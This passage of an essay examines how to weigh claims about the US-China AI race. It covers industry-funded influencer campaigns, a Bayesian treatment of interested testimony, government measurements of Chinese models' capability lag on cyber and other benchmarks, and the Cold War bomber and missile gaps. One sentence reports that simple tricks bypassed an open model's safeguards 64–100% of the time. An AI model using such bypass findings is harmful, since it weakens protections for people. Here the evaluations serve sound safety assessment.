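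Abiri (2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*) calls the belief behind these campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice". He also finds it in Congress, where supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI rules said that America would lose the race without the ban. It did not become law. Abiri argues that no country can gain a lasting lead by cutting safety rules, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. An assessor should record that he teaches law at Peking University, just as they would record a post at OpenAI. The figures come from Stanford's published index, so readers can check them independently.

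### Paying influencers to worry about China

In August 2025, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and part of its stated purpose was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". That October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported on an offshoot, Build American AI, a nonprofit that would run advertisements for the industry's legislative agenda, above all for federal rather than state regulation.

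In May 2026, *Wired* published Taylor Lorenz's investigation of Build American AI. According to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*, the investigation found that a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. Build American AI supplied the brief, which included sample scripts. The agency wanted women who posted about family and lifestyle and had left-leaning audiences. In one script, the speaker says she has "just learned" that China is trying to beat the United States in AI, worries that it might get her children's data and take American jobs, and ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!"

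The script contains no probability, no date, and no reason to think that a Chinese lead in AI would have either effect. Viewers also could not tell how many sources there were. Someone who saw ten such videos would seem to be hearing from ten worried mothers, when all ten opinions came from one brief.

The organisations that spread Wired's findings also had interests. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) is a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presented the story to foreign readers on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Its account of the fee and the script matches the newsletter's, but it is more careful in saying that "some" influencers hid the sponsorship, while the newsletter implies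 that all of them did.

People's Daily Online exaggerated how much Leading the Future had raised. It wrote "hundreds of millions of dollars", but *The Influence Machine* puts contributions and commitments at a little over $140 million. As late as September 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted just over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to all such groups combined.

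That $180 million includes money for candidates whose advertisements may never have mentioned China, and money from companies that want stricter rules, so it also doesn't measure how much the industry spent on warnings about China. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter regulation, received $1 million from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money stayed out of elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose a single candidate in New York. In July, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a new campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards.

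### Companies and critics with other interests

Not every company gains from making China look strong. The chipmaker Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers and calls export controls "misguided". It benefits if people believe that China will advance with or without American chips, because the controls would then seem to achieve nothing except lost sales.

Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls on chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as writing that democracies need better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Anthropic benefits most if China is seen as close behind but short of chips. The controls would also hold back companies that compete with Anthropic by giving their models away.

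Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said on the Stanford FSI podcast in the summer of 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months. He said it could be about 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Testers can check the first estimate against released models. The second deserves less weight because it is hypothetical and supports the action against distillation that Anthropic wants.

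His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, put the lead at around six months. She also said that China has many very talented researchers, who would have very capable models "even absent distillation". OpenAI too has campaigned against unauthorised distillation and wants the government to stop it, so Baker came close to making a true statement against interest when she played down its importance.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Baker and Chhabra both worked on President Biden's National Security Council staff and their companies have a similar interest in being seen as ahead of China but under pressure. A better test is whether people with opposed interests agree. If Nvidia and Anthropic both said that Chinese developers were short of advanced chips, their business interests would not explain the agreement. Chhabra pointed out that the heads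 of Chinese laboratories themselves complain about the shortage. Admitting to a shortage is awkward for companies trying to attract customers, although it may also help them ask Beijing for support.

Chinese state media publicise Chinese progress in AI, as the broadcaster CGTN did with IDC's spending forecast, and they also publicise American exaggeration. People's Daily Online called the 2026 US intelligence assessment "hysterical" and, in the same article, wrote of "significant shifts" in the balance of AI capabilities. Both messages can be true, since a country may be advancing quickly without meaning harm. But both serve the Chinese government, so an assessor should not treat either as an admission against Beijing's interests.

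Critics of the race story have funders as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer's article says helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking on China, and it gave OpenAI $30 million. The same donor therefore paid for work on both sides of the argument, so you can't infer a grantee's conclusions from the donor's name. CSET also produced the studies that undercut the inflated figures for Chinese spending. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), which an Austrian institute produced in cooperation with the defence ministry, disputes that there is a race at all. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the narrower case that China is not racing towards AGI. Outsiders can record such ties only if authors disclose them, which is one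 reason for disclosure rules for government advisers.

People sometimes acquire a stake in a claim after they come to believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China to advanced AI. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, which according to Transformer manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He now profits if others share his view, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. But the fund is also a sign that he was sincere, because someone who invests based on a forecast probably believes it.

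### How far a speaker should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a person's testimony should change our confidence in a claim. It needs three inputs: the probability we gave the claim before hearing the testimony, the chance that this speaker would make the claim if it were true, and the chance that they would make it if it were false.

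Suppose an assessor gives a 20% probability to the claim that China has an unreleased model better than any American one. An advocate whose company would gain from alarm now asserts it. The assessor thinks the advocate would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The updated probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or about 27%.

Now suppose the claim comes instead from an independent assessor, who would make it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 67%. This differs from the advocate's result because the ratio between the two chances is 8 for the assessor and 1.5 for the advocate. The advocate may still be sincere, since a sincere person who would have believed the claim on almost any evidence has the same low ratio as a cynical one.

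| What the assessor hears | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| The advocate makes the claim | 27% |
| Ten outlets repeat the advocate's claim without checking it | 27% |
| The same ten reports, wrongly counted as ten independent advocates | 94% |
| The independent assessor makes the claim | 67% |
| The advocate has every opportunity to make the claim and doesn't | 6% |

Ten outlets repeating the claim add no evidence, because they would have printed it whether or not it was true. Anyone who treats the repetitions as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and ends up almost certain on the word of one person with a stake in the claim. Some American officials made this mistake with Iraqi exiles' accounts before the 2003 war. A repetition does add evidence when the outlet checked the claim and would have dropped it if the check had failed.

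The last row of the table shows why statements against interest are so useful. The advocate would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, so silence lowers the probability that the claim is true from 20% to about 6%. You learn little when a company that always warns about China does so again, but a good deal when it passes up a chance to warn.

These inputs are guesses, and the one that matters most is the chance that the advocate would make the claim even if it were false. If that chance is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the advocate's word raises the probability to 43%. If it is 0.8, the probability barely rises, to 22%. The best guide to this chance is how often the advocate has raised alarms in the past and how often those alarms were justified.

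### Is this just an ad hominem argument?

Dismissing a claim because the speaker gains from it can be an ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker instead of what the speaker said. Albergotti raised a version of this objection when he reported on Wang's advertisement, writing that some critics would see Wang's proposals as self-interested hype but that this "simplistic lens is a huge mistake". The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, so an assessor who ignored everyone with a stake would be left with less informed sources.

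The objection is right about evidence that others can check. Once outsiders had run DeepSeek's R1, it no longer mattered why OpenAI or Scale AI had wanted Washington to worry about it, because the test results didn't depend on who announced them. Motive matters when a listener has only the speaker's word, as with Altman's "I've heard things" and Wang's unsourced factor of ten. In those cases, the speaker's interest is a reason to give the testimony less weight, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, which is why the advocate's testimony in the example still raised the estimate a little.

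When an expert stands to gain from a claim, the assessor should ask for the evidence. Baker said that each American company can see distillation only on its own platform. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can measure the whole problem alone, but the government could ask both for their records and compare them. If a company says its evidence is too sensitive to share with anyone, the assessor should weigh its claim only as testimony.

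The assessor has to apply the same rule to speakers they agree with, which means checking who paid for reassuring reports as well as alarming ones. Kaufmann's third sign of threat inflation is a demand for stronger evidence on one side than on the other, and a reader who checks only the hawks' funders makes the same error in favor of reassuring claims.

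## Testing the models a rival has released

Assessors of an open-weight model have an exact copy of what they are judging, which Cold War analysts lacked. A tester in Washington or London can give a Chinese model and an American one the same tasks, and repeat the test a year later on an identical copy. The developer can't substitute a better version for the test.

This evidence covers only released models. CAISI and UK AISI have done the most detailed tests of Chinese models. Both express their results as a capability lag, the time between a leading country's release of a model and a rival's release of one that performs equally well.

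### How CAISI measures the lag

In May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. It worked in six steps:

1. It committed itself to a set of benchmarks before it had any results, so it could not drop the ones that gave an unwelcome answer. The nine main tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
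2. It ran the weights on cloud servers under its own control, with the settings DeepSeek recommends.
3. It repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, a public set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got the same score. A mismatch would have pointed to a mistake in the set-up.
4. On tasks that involve writing and running code, it gave every model the same software tools and the same allowance of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.
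5. It combined the results into one ability score per model.
6. It plotted the scores against release dates, fitted a trend line for each country, and read off how many months separated the lines.

The fifth step uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. A plain average treats an easy question and a hard one alike. Item response theory uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once. CAISI treats models as the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

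p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The ratio of two models' odds is the same for every task, because the difficulty cancels out. CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in odds.

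OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio of the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 18.

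CAISI's trend lines put the Chinese frontier about eight months behind the American one. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so this cruder comparison gives the same gap.

### Two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek's own figures tell a different story. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. CAISI's scores, in per cent, show how both sides could report true numbers and disagree by six months:

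| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
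| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

The average gap is 35 points on the top three tests and 4 points on the other six. Someone could suggest a commanding American lead by publishing only the top three rows, or suggest that China had caught up by publishing only the mathematics scores, where DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests.

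CAISI's method protects against choosing tests after the fact, but the result still depends on CAISI's choices. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, although cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one main test each. Among the nine tests in the table, the three with the largest gaps carry half the total weight. That weighting suits someone who cares mainly about hacking and long programming jobs, but someone who wants a tutor for science students would weight the tests differently and find a shorter lag.

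A model may score well on public tests because it trained on the questions, which testers call contamination. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on PortBench, a held-out benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI also tested, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from PortBench being harder, unless both companies trained on the public questions to much the same extent. The comparison doesn't rule out contamination in DeepSeek's model, but the PortBench score alone isn't proof that DeepSeek cheated.

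Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests without training on the questions. Researchers call this "benchmaxxing" when the model does much worse in real use than on the tests. *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, considered this charge against the Beijing company Z.ai and judged its published scores to be genuine. The article said Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because high rankings move its share price, but many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they trail.

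Some benchmarks are also bad. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported on its reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found flaws in three and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's six-month-older GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-older Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

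China's estimated lag fell from eight months to six in a few weeks, but some of that change may come from the test suite. CAISI's July results did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed by 33 points.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

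The same month, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and range in difficulty from novice level to work for a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it at every level of difficulty. The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. On a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

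On UK AISI's cyber ranges, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the headline figure suggests. It scored below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led on cyber tasks. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

The two centres then jointly tested Kimi K3, July's third-ranked model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as "significantly below" the best American models at cyberattacks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

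They also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The leading American models scored 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases.

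Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because the centres calculated it from ExploitBench alone. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a three-point difference between two reports means little.

Kimi K3 did badly at hacking despite placing near the top of a general ranking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned very little about them from Claude's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude. But Moonshot AI may just have spent its effort on other skills, which would also fit the scores. Z.ai soon showed that a Chinese developer could improve quickly at hacking.

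### GLM-5.3 and the newest figures

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training. The company wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber skills had developed faster than it expected and that the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks.

Outsiders have largely confirmed this. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular ran 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly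 available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The paper also found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and gains from this finding, but others can rerun the test because the weights are public. In December 2026, GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model assessed, according to NIST's list of announcements.

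Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the organization's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

In July, UK AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, counting back from the day each open model came out. Epoch AI instead counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3's release, which may make it look as if China had slipped back. Counted from its release in August, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind.

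*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall figures, measuring the lag both at release and to the present. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. A lag measured to the present grows by one day every day until the next strong release, so anyone quoting one should give its date.

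DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so the gap narrowed between these two Chinese releases. But Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind in 2024. Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models suggest the lag has grown slightly. It once estimated the overall lag at three months, and in May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January.

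| Who measured it, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
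| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months by October, 4 to 5 at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days by 3 December, 64 at release |

CAISI compares China with the United States, while the other three compare open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons are roughly equivalent only as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December, was 177 days behind. A strong closed model from China would shorten the country's lag without changing the open-weight figure.

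### How "2.7%", "6%" and "eight months" can describe the same period

Reports on AI often give the gap between rival models as a percentage. Abiri, for example, cited Stanford's finding that it had shrunk from nine per cent to two. A percentage gap can shrink even if the rival isn't catching up, because no model can score more than 100%. As both models approach that limit, the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that few questions are left that could separate them.

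CAISI's formula shows how strong the effect is. Take the 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and imagine four tests, each made up of equally hard questions:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 solves | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 43 |
| 93.5% | 99.5% | 6 |
| 97.1% | 99.8% | 2.7 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. For the same two models in the same spring, a newspaper that relied on the easiest test would report a gap of 2.7%, another would report 6%, and CAISI would report eight months. The first two figures reflect how easy the test was more than they reflect China's AI capabilities.

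Percentages of a rating are even more misleading, because only differences between ratings have meaning on this kind of scale. GPT-5.5's score of 1260 is 460 points above DeepSeek's, which would put DeepSeek 37% behind. If CAISI added 10,000 to every model's score, the predictions would stay the same, but the gap would be 4%.

Measuring a gap in months can also mislead, because the frontier doesn't move at a constant speed. On CAISI's scale, the best American score rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, then by another 261 in the two months to GPT-5.5. More than half of the 460-point gap therefore opened in the last two of the eight months. UK AISI also warned that its finding of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

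A single score also can't show how a model's abilities differ between fields. GLM-5.3 ranked second in the world on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA, but it trailed by months on hacking. The leading models have advanced further on UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planned way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. A Chinese model that mastered The Last Ones now would be reaching the level that the leading models reached last spring.

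### Objections to the tests

PortBench would stop being a held-out test if CAISI published the questions, but keeping them private means outsiders can't check whether the test was designed for rivals to fail. CAISI also compiled the three mathematics benchmarks, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5, so its own tests don't all favour American models. The average gap falls from 14 points to 8 if a reader leaves out the two doubtful results, PortBench and the hacking puzzles (for which CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks). Most of the remaining gap comes from ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an outside foundation. CAISI could help address suspicions of bias by letting a few independent researchers inspect PortBench in confidence.

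Testers may also get weaker results from a model than its developer would, because they know it less well. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to tune its set-up for them. The effect varies by test. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% higher when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics. That difference would matter a great deal if the models were a few points apart, but it could not explain the 38-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on PortBench.

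Limits on tokens raise a similar worry, because a model that would eventually succeed may run out of tokens first. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, then tried 50 million on a larger set of tasks, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. It is harder to say whether equal token limits are fair when prices differ so much. At the prices UK AISI used, one full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run the Chinese model 71 times and needs only one success. Equal token limits are reasonable for judging which country builds the better model, but an assessor judging what a criminal or an army could do should also compare the models at equal cost.

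CAISI's cost comparisons have changed direction. In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average. In May 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that were much weaker or cost much more per token.

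That method is sensible for a buyer looking for the best American bargain. UK AISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, the closed model it matched on short cyber tasks, and found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. So the Chinese model costs at best about half as much as its American competitor in the first comparison, and about a forty-fifth as much in UK AISI's. Anyone claiming that Chinese AI is "cheaper" needs to specify the American model and the task.

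Officials' summaries of test results deserve the same suspicion as a company's advertising. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was true of hacking, where DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% on a benchmark called Cybench and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. But the two models nearly tied on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, with DeepSeek at 89.0% and GPT-5 at 89.8%. These scores appear in CAISI's December 2025 results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called Kimi only a "modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. Kimi scored no higher than DeepSeek on Cybench, but it scored 14 points higher on another hacking test and beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. An assessor who relies on official summaries could therefore understate a rival's capabilities.

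Finally, most of these lags are between public releases, and American companies may have much better models in-house. CAISI partly addressed this in its July report by including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. That shows more accurately what American developers can build, but ordinary customers can't get those versions, so they face a smaller gap on hacking tasks.

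Delays before release also affect the measured lag. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose an American company tests a finished model for three months and a Chinese company tests its own for a week. If the Chinese release comes 64 days after the American one, the Chinese company finished its model almost five months after the American company did. If a country's companies tested less before release, its measured lag could shrink even though its models were no better.

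## Estimating what cannot be seen: the bomber and missile gaps

Outsiders can't test a model that a rival keeps to itself, so they have to estimate its capabilities from indirect evidence. American intelligence agencies had the same problem in the 1950s, when they tried to count bombers and missiles in the Soviet Union, which kept foreigners out of most of its territory, and they overestimated both. The United States has since declassified many of the papers, so we can compare each agency's forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union actually had.

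### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at the Aviation Day display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets owned about twice as many as they had shown. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an introduction to a volume of declassified estimates, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once, and were probably all the Bisons in existence. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a more cautious account by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who notes that nobody has confirmed the repeated passes.

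The display seemed to support a calculation based on the one known Bison factory, at Fili in Moscow. Analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs, while the attachés watched new aircraft take off. The Air Force then assumed that:

- the factory used its floor space as efficiently as possible;
- it ran two shifts;
- output would rise along the "learning curve" that American aircraft makers had observed;
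- the Soviets would open a second factory once Fili reached its peak.

These assumptions implied a Soviet force of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy the targets analysts thought they wanted to hit. The reasoning was circular in Kaufmann's sense, because the supposed aim made the production figure believable and the figure then seemed to confirm the aim.

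In March 1956 the forecast entered a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies credited the Soviets with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears (a slower, propeller-driven bomber) and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The 1957 estimate raised the Bison figure to 500 by mid-1960. The Army's intelligence chief objected that reaching 500 by then would take more than ten new Bisons a month, when the Fili plant was building two or three. At Fili's rate, the Soviets would have about 180.

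CIA economists found another flaw in the Air Force's estimate. The agency had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but it could study Soviet military spending, and Ed Proctor's team knew how Soviet factories numbered their products. In the attachés' photographs, Bison tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each aircraft was made, and the dates left too little time to build aircraft with the missing numbers. The economists concluded that the Fili factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

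The U-2 spy plane provided more direct evidence. According to CIA (1992), the agency's history of the aircraft, the Air Force estimated in 1956 that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases that July and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House used the photographs to refuse the Air Force more B-52 bombers, but could not make the photographs public. When the CIA lowered its figures for Soviet bomber production that November, some members of Congress suspected that someone had inflated the old figures to help the Air Force or cut the new ones to save money.

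The CIA's history credits the photographs with ending the controversy over bomber strength, but the 1957 forecast was higher than the one before it. This may be partly because the CIA kept the photographs from many of its own analysts. A count of existing bombers also couldn't refute a forecast that the Soviets would build many more. In 1958 the agencies accepted that Bison production had virtually stopped at about 85 aircraft, and they put the whole heavy-bomber force at 100 to 125.

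### The missile gap

By then the agencies had begun to worry about Soviet missiles. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In a joint estimate that November, the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it ran a crash programme. Kaplan finds no solid evidence behind this figure. In his account, Air Force intelligence kept the number from the bomber estimate and replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs".

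Sputnik did not surprise the government, whose analysts had judged in March that the Soviets could orbit a satellite that year. President Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that he was not alarmed, but according to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, neither the press nor the public believed him. That autumn a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower the secret Gaither report, which warned that a surprise attack could destroy America's bombers on the ground. The panel did not know how weak the basis for the missile forecasts was.

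The first contrary evidence came from Soviet missile tests, which American radar could follow. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that CIA staff were hiding other tests from their director, Allen Dulles. An Air Force colonel led a search and found nothing to support the charge. Lanphier protested that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six could not be right if the Soviets were about to deploy 100. The two figures were inconsistent, as he said, because the forecast of 100 was wrong.

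A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to reach 30 to 40 missile tests by July 1959. When the panel met that August, the Soviets had carried out 25, and the panel dropped the idea that they were running a crash programme. The agencies lowered their forecasts for the next few years, but by August 1960 they could no longer agree on one. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces that month's estimate, which gives three. The agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any launch site outside the test range. In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

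John F. Kennedy often raised the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Military Wiki, Dulles briefed him on the conflicting estimates in July, while Eisenhower avoided rebutting him in public for fear of exposing the U-2 flights. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviets had already shot down a U-2 on 1 May and captured its pilot. Eisenhower also lacked proof that Kennedy was wrong. The U-2s had left large areas unphotographed, and the CIA was forecasting 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961.

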